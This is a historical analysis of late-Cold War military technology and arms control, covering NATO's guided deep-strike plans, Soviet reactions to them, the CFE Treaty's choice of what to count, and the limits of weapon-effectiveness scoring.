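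Another doubt was whether a country could afford enough guided weapons. GAO reported a preliminary estimate of $5.3 billion to equip the fronts of two American corps. The estimate included $90 million to produce 500 air-launched missiles, or $180,000 each, about 20 times the price of an unguided artillery rocket. The comparison is rough because the missile had a longer range and carried a more capable load, but at such prices a country might run out of guided weapons long before it ran out of launchers. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress to pay for complete packages of sensors, missiles and munitions, since parts of several incomplete packages would be of little use.

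The radar aircraft, JSTARS, was the most exposed part of the chain. Critics said it would have to fly so far from the front to survive that it would be virtually useless. Supporters replied that fighters and missiles would protect it, making it "survivable but not immortal". The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that JSTARS would probably have to stay farther back than planned, but that its value would decline slowly with distance and it could still watch the areas where Pact units made their final preparations. The office found the threat of a jammer built specifically against the radar harder to dismiss and called for more study of it.

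The Precision Location Strike System was meant to reduce this danger by locating the air-defence radars that threatened JSTARS. Congress and the Air Force declined to buy it, partly because of technical problems and partly because the Air Force no longer thought it worth the cost. The system had not met its accuracy or reliability requirements when they made that decision. It reportedly came close to meeting both afterwards, although it sometimes registered one transmitter as several.

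There would also be few radar aircraft. GAO's cost estimate assumed five Pave Mover radars, although early Pentagon analyses suggested that the United States might need many more. Suppose the enemy in the illustrative example shoots down or jams enough radars to cut side B's chance of finding a target from 0.6 to 0.2. Side B then loses two-thirds of its effect, even though all 1,000 of its launchers are intact.

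## What did the Soviet military fear from NATO's technology?

In an interview published in the Soviet military newspaper *Red Star* on 9 May 1984, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, said that new non-nuclear weapons promised to raise destructive potential "by at least an order of magnitude". They would bring conventional weapons "closer, so to speak, to weapons of mass destruction in terms of effectiveness" (translation from *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study by the American defence think tank CSBA). He was describing a trend, because NATO had few such weapons in service at the time.

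### Ogarkov's argument

Ogarkov's argument started from the limits of nuclear weapons. In 1983 he wrote that a country attacked with nuclear weapons would always have enough of its own left to do unacceptable damage in return, so only suicides would gamble on striking first. In the 1984 interview he called limited nuclear war a fantasy, because any use of nuclear weapons would lead both sides to use all of them. On this view, a nuclear arsenal could deter an attack but was of little use for fighting a war. A conventional weapon that could do some of the same jobs was more worrying, because a government might use it.

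For the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research institute, FitzGerald (1987) collected dozens of statements by other Soviet officers in *Marshal Ogarkov and The New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs*. Major General Makarevskiy wrote in 1980 that the new weapons could take over many tasks previously assigned only to tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for the battlefield. V. Kuznetsov added in 1986 that they left no radioactive contamination to endanger the attacker's own troops. They also needed no ranging shots, which made surprise easier.

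Comparing conventional weapons to tactical nuclear weapons makes more sense for particular targets, such as an airfield, a command post or a column of tanks. An army could now hope to destroy these with a few accurate missiles, although no conventional warhead had the blast of a typical tactical nuclear weapon.

Ogarkov also expected longer-range conventional weapons to draw a whole country into the fighting at once, which had not been possible in earlier wars. The first operations of a war would therefore matter far more than before, and an army that started badly might not have time to recover.

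Under Lanchester's square law, a rough measure, a tenfold gain in effectiveness for NATO alone would have offset being outnumbered about 3.2 to 1, far more than the Pact's declared lead in tanks. But Ogarkov was talking about the destructive potential of weapons, not the effectiveness of whole units in battle.

Marshal Ogarkov wrote in 1981 that weapons now changed every 10 to 12 years and that Soviet military thinking had no right to lag behind them. Mary FitzGerald's *Marshal Ogarkov on the Modern Theater Operation* (1986) traces this theme in his writings back to 1971. By 1983 he was warning against "inertia of thought" and calling for bold experiments, even if they meant discarding old traditions.

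### Six to ten minutes

*Soviet Responses to FOFA* quotes a November 1985 *Red Star* article in which Major General I. Vorob'yev wrote that Assault Breaker needed six to ten minutes to find and destroy a target. Soviet troops would have only that long to move away or protect themselves. He also estimated that such systems, together with other guided munitions and automated artillery fire control, could reduce engagement times by a factor of 10 to 15.

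His figures imply that the older process took one to two and a half hours. A column on the road could drive far from its last known position in that time, but not in ten minutes.

Vorob'yev's figure of six to ten minutes must have been an estimate of what the design might achieve, because the programme had ended three years earlier without testing the whole chain against moving targets. His article is good evidence of what worried a Soviet general, but not of what NATO could do in 1985.

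He compared this pace with the Second World War, when a Soviet regiment or battalion often had three or four days to prepare an offensive. Preparing an attack is a different task from escaping a missile, but the same commanders and staffs had to do both, and being used to working over several days left them poorly prepared for either.

### Why Soviet plans were vulnerable

McConnell (1989) writes in *Soviet Military Strategy Towards 2010* that, until May 1987, Soviet strategy was to answer any attack with an immediate offensive and continue until the enemy was completely defeated. This required large forces to arrive at the front on time and in order. An army that planned to stay behind fortifications would have had less to fear from NATO's technology.

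The system of echelons was originally a response to nuclear weapons. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, a history of these debates, traces it to the 1960s, when Soviet planners needed to spread their troops out so that a nuclear strike would not destroy them, but also to mass them to break through NATO's defences. So they arranged the forces in several waves far to the rear. Once the offensive began, the waves would converge on the front, where they would be too close to NATO's own soldiers for NATO to use tactical nuclear weapons safely.

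Long-range guided weapons threatened this solution at its weakest point because they could hit the later waves on roads and railways, before those waves reached the protection of the front. A defender with enough range could also strike before the attack arrived, which left the attacker with less control over when the battle began.

The Soviet plan depended on a fast advance, and delay alone could ruin it. CIA's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989), a secret estimate that the American intelligence agencies produced in February of that year, described Soviet concerns. Soviet planners had once expected rapid breakthroughs but now feared "gnawing through" one defensive line after another. They also feared that NATO would cut the battlefield off from reinforcements. Without substantial early reinforcement from the Soviet Union, they might lack the superiority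 needed for a fast advance.

By the agencies' figures, the Pact's ammunition would last longer if its forces broke through quickly. If NATO's forward defences collapsed within three days, the Pact's stocks in the western theatre would support an offensive for up to 90 days. If the breakthrough took two weeks or more, the stocks would last only 30 to 45 days in total, unless the Pact brought more from elsewhere. Those extra supplies would have had to travel along the routes that NATO planned to attack.

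Soviet command methods made it harder to react quickly. Staffs followed norms for how long each step should take, which could be adjusted to the time available. But Soviet writers warned that decisions would become much worse if the time was cut too far. *Soviet Responses to FOFA* describes a related problem among junior officers and soldiers. The army taught them battlefield tasks as drills, and "initiative" usually meant choosing the right drill. A company commander with ten minutes to save his vehicles could not wait for a divisional staff to replan the march, and neither his training nor the society he came from had prepared him to act alone.

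Computers could have helped Soviet staffs work faster, but the Soviet Union was behind in electronics. The CIA described the Soviet economy as technologically backward and thought that the country's generals wanted to avoid falling further behind. McConnell argued that Western armed forces got much of their information technology almost as a by-product of competitive civilian industries. Moscow had no such industries and would have to pay to build them first. McConnell was writing mainly about space weapons, but a network of battlefield sensors and computers needed the same kinds of components.

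### What Soviet officers proposed

One response was to strengthen the first wave so that less would depend on the forces behind it. The Soviet Union could move divisions forward or give the units already there better equipment, and for years it had been sending those units new tanks, artillery, fighting vehicles and helicopters. Some Western observers probably went too far in concluding that the later echelons no longer mattered much and that NATO was preparing to attack a shrinking target. According to the 1989 estimate, the Pact still gave priority to large reinforcements before a war, and even the Soviet forces already in Central Europe would need two to three weeks to prepare for a sustained offensive.

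Moving divisions forward would also alert NATO, so Moscow would have to choose between surprise and getting its troops to the front reliably. The CFE Treaty's limit on tanks in the central zone later restricted such moves further.

The General Staff also revived an idea from the Second World War. An *operational manoeuvre group*, built around a reinforced armoured division, would slip through NATO's defences early in the war and attack guided weapons, headquarters and nuclear weapons in the rear. Soviet forces first practised this in the Zapad-81 exercise. If it worked, the group would be deep among NATO's units before the long-range strikes could take effect.

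Troops farther back would have to hide. Vorob'yev wanted their commanders to use terrain carefully, prepare field defences and mislead the enemy about where their units were, practices the Soviet military called *maskirovka*. Units might also change their routes and timing, spread out as if they expected a nuclear attack, and rely on stronger air defences. But a dispersed army moves more slowly, which was one of the things Soviet planners were most anxious to avoid.

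To speed up decisions, the General Staff pressed for automated command systems and new working methods for staffs. Soviet military writers began to ask more of platoon, company and battalion officers, praising not only ordinary initiative but also *smekalka* (improvising when no drill fitted the situation) and *tvorchestvo* (choosing drills imaginatively). *Soviet Responses to FOFA* doubted that exhortation would be enough in an army whose officers had grown up learning to avoid responsibility.

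In 1984 Vorob'yev also recommended that Soviet forces find NATO's guided-weapon systems through active reconnaissance and destroy them with pre-emptive fire. This was a sensible way to deal with a small number of valuable radars and launchers. But it would have made a crisis more dangerous, because Soviet commanders would have had to decide whether NATO was about to attack and act before they could be sure.

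The Soviet Union wanted reconnaissance-strike complexes of its own. At first it assembled them from existing units and weapons. Reconnaissance units reported to a centre that assessed targets, and a group of weapons stood ready to fire as soon as the centre identified one. Soviet officials said that NATO's plans had forced them into this. The American study of 1987 questioned that explanation and described the complexes as part of a broader Soviet preparation for war with the West. In Zapad-83, Soviet troops practised both defending against NATO's guided weapons and using their own complexes together with manoeuvre groups.

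The Soviet army was never re-equipped to put these ideas into practice. Ogarkov admitted in the mid-1980s that there were not enough of the new weapons. He had quarrelled with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over the war in Afghanistan and over what to buy, and he lost his post as chief of the General Staff in September 1984. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* attributes the failure of his reforms to a lack of political support and, later, of money. In the last years of Leonid Brezhnev's rule, which ended in 1982, the General Staff had argued for larger budgets and more military control over industrial priorities. After 1985 such demands had no chance, because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to move resources away from the military.

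Many Western analysts thought Ogarkov lost his post because he had demanded new technology. FitzGerald found no sign of a dispute on that point in the Soviet military's published writings, and Ogarkov's successor, Marshal Akhromeyev, described the threat in much the same terms in early 1985. The two accounts are compatible, because Soviet leaders could have agreed with Ogarkov about NATO's weapons but refused to pay for the technology he wanted. A dispute over money would be very unlikely to appear in published articles.

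### How sincere was the fear?

In a propaganda campaign, Soviet newspapers presented Follow-on Forces Attack as a plan for American aggression at Europe's expense. One writer claimed it would cost European governments an extra $30 billion, much of it spent on American weapons. According to *Soviet Responses to FOFA*, the campaign aimed to divide the United States from its allies, delay or prevent NATO's purchases, and justify Soviet military spending at home.

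Soviet public statements did not always match what officers wrote for one another. Nikolai Portugalov told readers of *Moscow News* in December 1984 that nobody could tell an approaching conventional cruise missile from a nuclear one, so the side under attack would have to answer with nuclear weapons. Yet Soviet military journals extensively discussed how a European war might stay conventional throughout. Portugalov's warning made NATO's plans sound more frightening to Europeans, but the Soviet military does not seem to have relied on it in its planning.

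Some officers also exaggerated what NATO had. Several wrote about conventionally armed Pershing II missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles, but FitzGerald pointed out in 1986 that the United States had no conventionally armed version of either. She also cautioned that Soviet writers often presented their own plans as American ones. A Soviet article about NATO's wish to fight without nuclear weapons might therefore reflect Soviet intentions as much as Soviet fears.

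Secret Soviet material is better evidence than propaganda. Soviet military intelligence warned in 1978 that NATO might be close to a technological surprise, and from 1980 the General Staff's classified journal published many articles on Western precision weapons and the doctrines that went with them. According to *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers found the new conventional weapons even more ominous than the arrival of nuclear ones. Soviet theorists had begun discussing a revolution in warfare in the mid-1970s, several years before NATO adopted the concept that the propaganda attacked. Large exercises that cost money and disrupted training also suggest that the concern was more than propaganda.

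Soviet thinking also changed for reasons other than technology. General Andrian Danilevich, who had reportedly written much of what appeared under Ogarkov's name, described the change in a December 1990 interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull. In the early 1970s the General Staff had expected the conventional phase of a war to last hours or days. By 1977 it expected five or six days, and by 1980 or 1981 it thought the whole war might stay conventional. Danilevich attributed this to a finding that nuclear use would be catastrophic and to NATO's growing caution about nuclear weapons in its exercises. His account is compatible with a fear of precision weapons, since NATO's conventional advantages would matter more the longer a war remained conventional.

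He also said that in the 1970s the Soviet military had deceived the Americans into thinking its nuclear and other advanced technologies were better than they were. So public Soviet statements could exaggerate either the enemy's technology or the Soviet Union's own.

The General Staff also had a reason to emphasise the threat, because a technological revolution was a good argument for a larger budget. That does not make the concern false. A study released by the US Department of Defense reports that after the Soviet Union ended, the Russian military still argued that guided deep-strike weapons and the systems connecting them were revolutionising war. By then, Russian officers considered reconnaissance and command systems the main source of superiority.

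The Pentagon tried to increase this fear. Andrew Marshall wrote in his 2002 foreword to Krepinevich that his office noticed the Soviet concern in the mid to late 1970s and concluded that further investment in reconnaissance-strike complexes would be useful because it would intensify that concern. Marshall did not explain the benefit there, but one likely benefit is that Moscow would have to compete in electronics, where it was weak, and would have less money for tanks.

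He was recalling events from many years earlier, and his account does not show that any particular programme was funded for this purpose. Still, Soviet alarm is a poor measure of American capability, because at least one office in Washington wanted to increase it. American specialists later thought that Soviet analysts of the Assault Breaker tests had greatly overestimated what the United States could do. The officers who wrote about a ten-minute strike cycle may have been sincerely describing a weapon that existed mostly in plans.

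The Soviet military feared NATO's technology even though its own ground forces were well armed. According to the 1989 estimate, the Soviet Union could "match or exceed" NATO's capabilities in nearly every major category of ground forces' weapons. The estimate gives NATO's deep-attack weapons as an example of what had driven the Soviet effort to improve these weapons. The Soviet improvements included a new tank that could fire guided missiles through its gun, and artillery with better fire control was on the way.

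The judgement also covered weapons, but the Soviets worried mostly about the sensors that found targets and how quickly the information reached a launcher. Elsewhere in the estimate, the CIA and the other agencies described a military technology gap with the West that Moscow was still trying to close, and major gaps in the air forces. Even if Soviet tanks were as good as NATO's, the columns bringing them to the front remained exposed to attack.

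The agencies did not expect a quick Soviet answer. They predicted that most new Soviet weapons up to 2000 would be improved versions of existing ones. They thought the generals would support Gorbachev's plan to modernise civilian industry, because the weapons the generals wanted depended on the same technologies. They also thought the military would probably accept the promise of future benefits until the mid-1990s and not press to field costly high-technology weapons on a full scale before then.

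## Why did the negotiators leave these capabilities out?

The governments chose the treaty's five categories during the talks. The negotiating mandate, which 23 states concluded in Vienna on 10 January 1989, named no categories. It covered "conventional armed forces, which include conventional armaments and equipment" on land in Europe, a description that fits a guided missile or a truck carrying a radar as well as a tank.

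### What the mandate ruled out

The mandate is an annex to the CSCE's *Concluding Document of the Vienna Meeting 1986* (1989), which came out of a conference of 35 European and North American states. The mandate excluded naval forces, chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and everything outside the area from the Atlantic to the Urals. It also didn't cover satellites, because it applied only to forces based on land. It did not exclude guided munitions, ground-based sensors, command systems or radar aircraft stationed in Europe.

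Weapons that could fire both nuclear and conventional warheads caused more trouble. Lellouche and Paolini (1989), in *Conventional forces and arms limitation in Europe*, a French study for the United Nations, report that Moscow first wanted to include tactical nuclear weapons in the talks, but gave this up after sounding out Western governments. In August 1988 it proposed instead that the talks should not exclude a conventional weapon merely because it could also carry a nuclear charge. The mandate contains nearly the same rule. The negotiators could therefore have discussed launchers for conventional missiles, even those that could also fire nuclear ones.

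Concern about nuclear weapons explains at best part of why the CFE Treaty set no ceiling on missile launchers. NATO had some reason to avoid discussing them. Lellouche and Paolini feared that Moscow would use talks about launchers, guns and aircraft to strip NATO of its battlefield nuclear weapons. But NATO accepted ceilings on guns and aircraft, even though dual-use guns and aircraft made up more than 95 per cent of its tactical nuclear delivery systems.

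Under the mandate, governments were also to concentrate at first on the forces most directly related to its objectives, which included preventing surprise attack and large-scale offensives. The governments were to exchange enough information for "a meaningful comparison of the capabilities of the forces involved". The treaty eventually required only sparse technical data, much less than such a comparison would need.

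### Two counts of the same armies

Before the talks opened, each alliance published its own figures for both sides. NATO released a 28-page report in November 1988, which the Los Angeles Times summarised in *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*. The Warsaw Pact's defence ministers replied in late January 1989 with a full page in *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. The table's figures include those in the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*.

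| Category | NATO forces, by NATO's count | Pact forces, by NATO's count | NATO forces, by the Pact's count | Pact forces, by the Pact's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 16,424 | 51,500 | 30,690 | 59,470 |
| Artillery | 13,857 | 43,400 | 57,060 | 71,560 |
| Combat aircraft | 3,977 | 8,250 | 11,205 | 10,659 |
| Helicopters | 2,419 | 3,700 | 5,270 | 2,785 |
| Anti-tank weapons | 18,240 | 44,200 | 18,070 | 11,465 |
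| Personnel | 2.2 million | 3.1 million | 3.7 million | 3.6 million |

By NATO's count, the Pact had more than three times as many tanks and artillery pieces as NATO. By the Pact's count, it had about twice as many tanks and only a quarter more artillery, while NATO had more helicopters and anti-tank weapons. The Pact also claimed that NATO had a significant lead in ground-support aircraft, although it counted similar total numbers of combat aircraft on the two sides.

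Different counting rules explain much of the gap. NATO counted guns of 100 millimetres and above. The Pact counted those of 75 millimetres and above, which helped its case because NATO had many more guns between the two sizes. NATO counted only main battle tanks, while the Pact also counted lighter ones.

NATO's 1988 count also left out weapons in storage, because NATO said it could not count the Warsaw Pact's. This made its own forces look smaller. In November 1990 NATO held 22,757 tanks, about 6,300 more than in the 1988 count, even without those it had acquired from East Germany. The 1990 figure comes from a Congressional Budget Office memorandum printed in the Senate record after *Statement of Ambassador R. James Woolsey*. Woolsey was the chief American negotiator.

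The largest difference between the two sides' personnel counts arose because the Pact counted navies and air forces. NATO had about twice as many naval personnel in and around Europe as the Pact. Counting them supported the Pact's claim of "rough parity", while NATO's case that the Pact should make much deeper cuts was stronger without them.

The Pact's ministers defended their method by calling armed forces "an integral organism" whose branches complement one another. They argued that only a count of all the branches together could show the real balance. Soviet officers reasoned similarly about sensors, command posts and missiles. But the ministers used the argument to justify counting sailors and ships' crews, and the figures the Los Angeles Times printed have no line for sensors, command systems or ammunition.

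Each alliance claimed that the other had more helicopters and combat aircraft. That probably made ceilings on them easier to accept, because each alliance could present the ceilings to its own public as a gain.

### The fight over combat aircraft

The hardest argument about what to count was over aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to preserve the Warsaw Pact's lead in combat aircraft. Soviet negotiators said NATO could build more if it wanted equality. NATO wanted both sides to reduce to the same level, which would have required the Soviet Union to give up thousands.

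The definition mattered because Moscow could keep every aircraft that fell outside it. The Pact wanted to define aircraft by mission, and argued that interceptors were not offensive because they did not support ground troops. NATO wanted to define aircraft by capability, and objected that the Pact's approach would create "a legal hiding place". An air force could call a fighter an interceptor and still use it to attack targets on the ground.

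The Soviet Union had also transferred 500 aircraft from land to naval units and wanted to exclude them, since the talks did not cover navies. It saw these aircraft as a counterweight to those on NATO's carriers. NATO's negotiators replied that a fighter with naval markings could still take part in an offensive on land.

In September 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, suggested publicly that the treaty might have to leave combat aircraft to later talks. He met the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in New York late that month, and by early October they had agreed that no country could have more than 5,150 of these aircraft, the lowest figure the Soviet high command would accept. The negotiators in Vienna approved this limit, and on 15 October they set the ceiling for each group of states at 6,800.

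The settlement largely adopted NATO's definition of combat aircraft, but it let a single country hold up to 76 per cent of its group's aircraft ceiling, compared with 67 per cent for tanks. The higher share favoured the Soviet Union, which also kept its land-based naval aircraft out of the binding limits.

NATO's negotiators understood that a weapon's official mission is a poor guide to what it can do. But neither side's definition would have distinguished a fighter with guided bombs from one with unguided bombs.

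### Did the Pact ask for limits on guided weapons?

At least one Pact government sought cuts in precision weapons well before the CFE mandate existed. In May 1987 the Polish leader, Wojciech Jaruzelski, called for gradual, mutually agreed cuts in conventional weapons in Central Europe, starting with those that had the greatest "power and fire precision" and were suited to sudden attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Poland Offers New Version of 1957 Arms Reduction Proposal* reported that he gave no specific proposals. *Polish Disarmament Initiatives in the 1980s and the Jaruzelski Plan* describes the plan in stronger terms, as including the elimination of precision-guided tactical weapons.

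The idea is missing from a Soviet journalist's outline of the Pact's joint plan of July 1988 for the new talks. The outline appears in FBIS's *JPRS Report* (1988), a collection of translations by an American government agency. Under the plan, the two sides would exchange data, inspect each other's forces, remove imbalances, each cut 500,000 men and then reorganise what was left. In an article in the same collection, East Germany's defence minister, Heinz Kessler, complained that NATO's decisions that spring had emphasised "new and increasingly perfected types of weapons". So Pact leaders still objected to NATO's technology, even though their plan for the talks had no separate step to deal with it.

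Other Soviet offers in 1988 concerned platforms. In July Mikhail Gorbachev offered to reduce Soviet air strength in Eastern Europe if the United States cancelled its plan to move 72 F-16 fighters from Spain to Italy.

Neither the Federation of American Scientists' account of the main disputes nor the Congressional Budget Office's memorandum mentions a Pact proposal in 1989 or 1990 to limit guided munitions, sensors or command systems. This is weak evidence that the Pact made no such proposal, because the participants had agreed to keep their proceedings confidential, and both accounts are American and concentrate on what ended up in the treaty. It is unclear whether the Pact asked for such limits and failed to get them, or never asked.

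Soviet commentators had earlier warned that NATO's deep-strike plans could make talks fail. In August 1985 Andrei Kokoshin, of Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada, wrote that carrying out the plans could "undermine all chances for success" in negotiations on forces in Central Europe. *Soviet Responses to FOFA* quotes this as part of the Soviet campaign against the plans. Kokoshin was writing about the older talks in Vienna, which did fail, but they had already been stuck for a decade when NATO approved Follow-on Forces Attack in 1984. Moscow signed the CFE Treaty in 1990 even though NATO had not given up the concept.

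### Weapons that take ground

NATO explained its focus on heavy weapons in November 1988, saying that it wanted to remove disparities in the weapons that could be used to launch a surprise attack and hold territory. Tanks can be used for both, while guided missiles can destroy a bridge or a column of vehicles but cannot hold territory.

The negotiators left anti-tank weapons out of the treaty partly because armies use them mainly to stop armoured attacks, so a limit could have made offensives easier. Both alliances had included these weapons in their published counts, and each claimed that the other had more. Limiting them would also have required a long argument about definitions. The two counts almost agreed on how many NATO had, but NATO's figure for the Warsaw Pact was nearly four times the Pact's own.

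This explanation is weaker for long-range strike systems, because the treaty limited combat aircraft and attack helicopters, which cannot hold territory either. The focus on territory reflected what NATO feared most, but the Pact had different fears. Soviet officers thought that accurate long-range weapons made surprise attack easier, and according to the CIA, Moscow negotiated partly to reduce NATO's supposed capability for surprise attack. A Soviet diplomat could have used the mandate's own objectives to argue for limits on missiles.

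### What inspectors could count

The attempt to limit troop numbers is one good test of how much verification mattered. In early 1990 all the parties tentatively agreed to limit American and Soviet troops to just under 200,000 each in Central Europe, with another 30,000 Americans allowed elsewhere on the continent. The final treaty has no such limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, verification was the main obstacle to limits on military personnel. Negotiators could not agree on whether to count reservists, naval infantry or soldiers in transit, and American officials thought an accurate count might be impossible while armies were reorganising. The negotiators left the problem for later talks.

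If governments would drop a limit because they could not check it, even after accepting it in principle, they had little reason to propose one on shells and radios, which are far easier to hide than tanks. Even tanks and guns were hard to check. When the Soviet Union declared its holdings in November 1990, some NATO officials suspected that it had left out as many as 40,000 weapons. American intelligence had lost track of much of what the Soviets had moved east of the Urals. Three months later, the gap between the Soviet declaration and American estimates had narrowed to fewer than 3,000 weapons.

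The difficulty of inspection does not explain every omission. A missile launcher is about as easy to count as a rocket launcher, and in some cases the same vehicle can fire both. By August 1988, American inspectors were watching the Soviets dismantle missile launchers under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Large radar aircraft are even easier to find, and only a few were planned. If the governments had wanted to limit missile launchers and radar aircraft, they could have set ceilings that inspectors were able to check.

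### NATO's lead

The omission suited NATO. In its 1991 memorandum, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected NATO's "historical edge" in quality to give it the advantage if both sides had equal numbers of weapons. The CBO estimated the balance of ground forces in Central Europe after full mobilisation, using scores that reflected both the number and quality of weapons. In 1988 the Warsaw Pact was ahead by about 1.5 to 1. After the Pact's unilateral cuts and its collapse as an alliance, NATO and the Soviet Union alone were roughly level. The treaty would then put NATO ahead by 1.7 to 1.

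The office warned that these ratios were only a rough guide. They also do not isolate the effect of the omission, because the final step includes large Soviet cuts in tanks and guns. But they show that Washington knew before the Senate approved the treaty that it could expect an advantage under equal ceilings.

That is evidence of a motive for leaving these capabilities out, but not of a decision to do so. In his closing statement, Woolsey described the treaty as a set of "reasonable and decent fences" that would restrain every country's excesses. He did not mention NATO's technology, but that proves little either way, because a chief negotiator would hardly have boasted about it to the other side.

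This kind of motive has a Soviet precedent. Lellouche and Paolini argue that Moscow had little interest in the earlier Vienna talks in the 1970s because it was re-equipping its army with new tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and ground-attack aircraft, and did not want an agreement to slow the programme down. Around 1979, with most of the work finished, it began to propose cuts in troops but not in weapons. In 1989 NATO was the side with new weapons on the way. Its governments would have had good reason to resist limits on them, though they would not have needed to if nobody proposed any.

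The treaty's structure also protected these capabilities. Lellouche and Paolini expected Moscow to seek trades between different kinds of weapons, as NATO had in December 1975, when it offered to withdraw 54 fighter-bombers, 36 missile launchers and 1,000 nuclear warheads in exchange for the withdrawal of five Soviet divisions with 1,700 tanks. Trading Soviet tanks for limits on American sensors and missiles would have been a similar exchange. But the treaty set a separate, equal ceiling for each category, so the Soviet Union had to give up its surplus tanks without getting anything in another category in return.

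### What Moscow wanted from a treaty

In February 1989, American intelligence agencies judged that Gorbachev sought agreements in order to move resources into the civilian economy, improve the Soviet Union's reputation abroad, and prevent or delay NATO's deployment of advanced weapons. If NATO modernised more slowly, the Soviet Union would have less need to match it. The agencies thought this benefit was probably worth more to Moscow in the long run than the direct savings from the cuts it had already announced.

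Most of the agencies saw economic revival as the main purpose of Gorbachev's military policies, but the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed. The director thought the new Soviet doctrine of "sufficient" forces was designed mainly to prepare arms proposals, raise Western hopes of large cuts and weaken support for NATO's modernisation. The director expected Moscow to return to its traditional, expensive military buildup if Gorbachev had not achieved his minimum goals by the mid-1990s.

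On either view, Moscow wanted to slow the technology the treaty did not limit. It may have expected the treaty to do this without a clause on guided weapons. The CIA wrote that Soviet foreign policy aimed to reduce political support in NATO countries for military spending. If Western voters no longer feared Soviet tanks, their parliaments might refuse to pay for missiles and radar aircraft. That would have slowed NATO without limiting the reconnaissance-strike complexes the Soviet military wanted for itself.

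Gorbachev had also given away some of his bargaining power. In December 1988, three months before the talks began, he announced unilateral cuts that included 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft in the area from the Atlantic to the Urals. He might have tried to trade these cuts for NATO restraint on technology, but he needed the resources at home, and a long negotiation would have delayed the savings.

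### Fear of another deadlock

Disputes over basic numbers had blocked the earlier talks for most of their duration, and the negotiators in Vienna knew this could happen again. On 18 January 1989 Shevardnadze said that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics" and warned that long arguments about categories of weapons and how to count troops could hold up the new talks.

The negotiators mostly followed this advice. They left troop limits for later, moved naval aircraft into a separate declaration, and nearly postponed limits on combat aircraft. A proposal to limit guided munitions or command networks would have raised harder questions than any of these, and by the autumn of 1990 the negotiators would have had no time to answer them. But the lack of time in 1990 does not explain why such limits were apparently missing from the agenda in March 1989, when nobody knew how quickly the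 talks would move.

No single explanation covers all the omissions. Difficulty of inspection is most convincing as an explanation for munitions and communications equipment. It is least convincing for missile launchers and radar aircraft, which were more likely left out because NATO did not want limits on them and Moscow did not want limits badly enough to hold up a treaty it needed for other reasons. Soviet negotiating instructions or NATO working papers from 1989 could confirm or refute this, especially if they recorded a Soviet demand that NATO refused.

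## Could the treaty have counted quality?

US Army analysts had been scoring the quality of weapons since the early 1970s to compare divisions with different equipment. In principle, the CFE negotiators could have used this method to cap each side's total score, so an army with better tanks would have been allowed fewer of them. They could also have tried to limit the munitions, missiles or tests that made forces more effective.

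### Effectiveness scores

The Army's method gives each weapon a *weapon effectiveness index*, which compares it with others of its kind on firepower, mobility and ability to survive an attack. The Congressional Budget Office used these scores in a June 1988 study of the balance in Europe. The reference tank was the American M60A1, with an index of 1.00. The M60A3, with better fire control and a better power train, scored 1.11, and the new M1A1 scored 1.34.

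Each category of weapon also has a weight for its contribution to the unit's mission. For defence in Europe, the weight was 94 for a tank and 3.7 for a rifle. The total for a unit is:

score = sum of (number × effectiveness index × category weight)

Dividing this by 130,458, the score of a standard American armoured division, gives the unit's value in *armoured division equivalents*.

Suppose two armies have 300 tanks each, and one has M60A1s while the other has M1A1s:

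- M60A1s: 300 × 1.00 × 94 = 28,200, or 0.22 armoured division equivalents
- M1A1s: 300 × 1.34 × 94 = 37,788, or 0.29 armoured division equivalents

The CFE Treaty would count 300 tanks in each army. Under a ceiling on scores, the army with M60A1s could add 102 more tanks before the two armies' scores were equal.

The Congressional Budget Office also worked out the score of a whole illustrative division.

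| Category | Number | Score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 300 | 34,122 | 28% |
| Antitank weapons | 690 | 25,112 | 21% |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 228 | 16,188 | 13% |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 500 | 15,000 | 12% |
| Rifles and machine guns | 2,295 | 10,088 | 8% |
| Artillery | 93 | 9,504 | 8% |
| Attack helicopters | 39 | 5,777 | 5% |
| Mortars | 95 | 5,170 | 4% |
| Air-defence guns | 24 | 1,344 | 1% |
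| Total | | 122,305 | |

This division is worth 0.94 armoured division equivalents.

In a treaty, every government would want its own weapons to score low so that it could keep more of them. The division's artillery scores slightly less than its rifles and machine guns. Moscow led in artillery, so it would have had reason to defend that result and NATO would have had reason to dispute it.

Small changes in the weights can change which army scores higher. Suppose one army has 400 tanks and 100 guns, another has 300 tanks and 200 guns, and every weapon has an index of 1.00. With the Army's weights of 94 for a tank and 99 for a gun, the second army leads by 48,000 to 47,500. If the negotiators lowered the weight of a gun to 80, the first army would lead by 45,600 to 44,200.

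No measurement could have settled such a dispute, because the Army got its weights by pooling the opinions of military experts. The weights also depended on whether a unit was attacking or defending. Both alliances claimed to be the defender, so choosing a set of weights would have meant arguing about who planned to attack whom.

American specialists didn't agree among themselves either. According to the Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017), the scores spread through the Defense Department, which gradually abandoned them because they were subjective. In *Correlation of Forces* (1993), Major David Hogg compared four methods of measuring combat power and complained that "no one agrees on the bases of measurement". He added that the Soviets used "hard" numbers, which American planners found too detailed or too complex. The two sides would therefore have started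 from different kinds of calculation.

A score can also go out of date because of something the other side does. In the 1980s the Soviet Union began fitting its tanks with reactive armour. The defence analyst Phillip Karber thought this could make 95 per cent of NATO's infantry antitank missiles less effective. The US Army believed it could modify the missiles in response. Under a treaty based on scores, each such change could have reopened the question of how much equipment everyone was allowed to keep.

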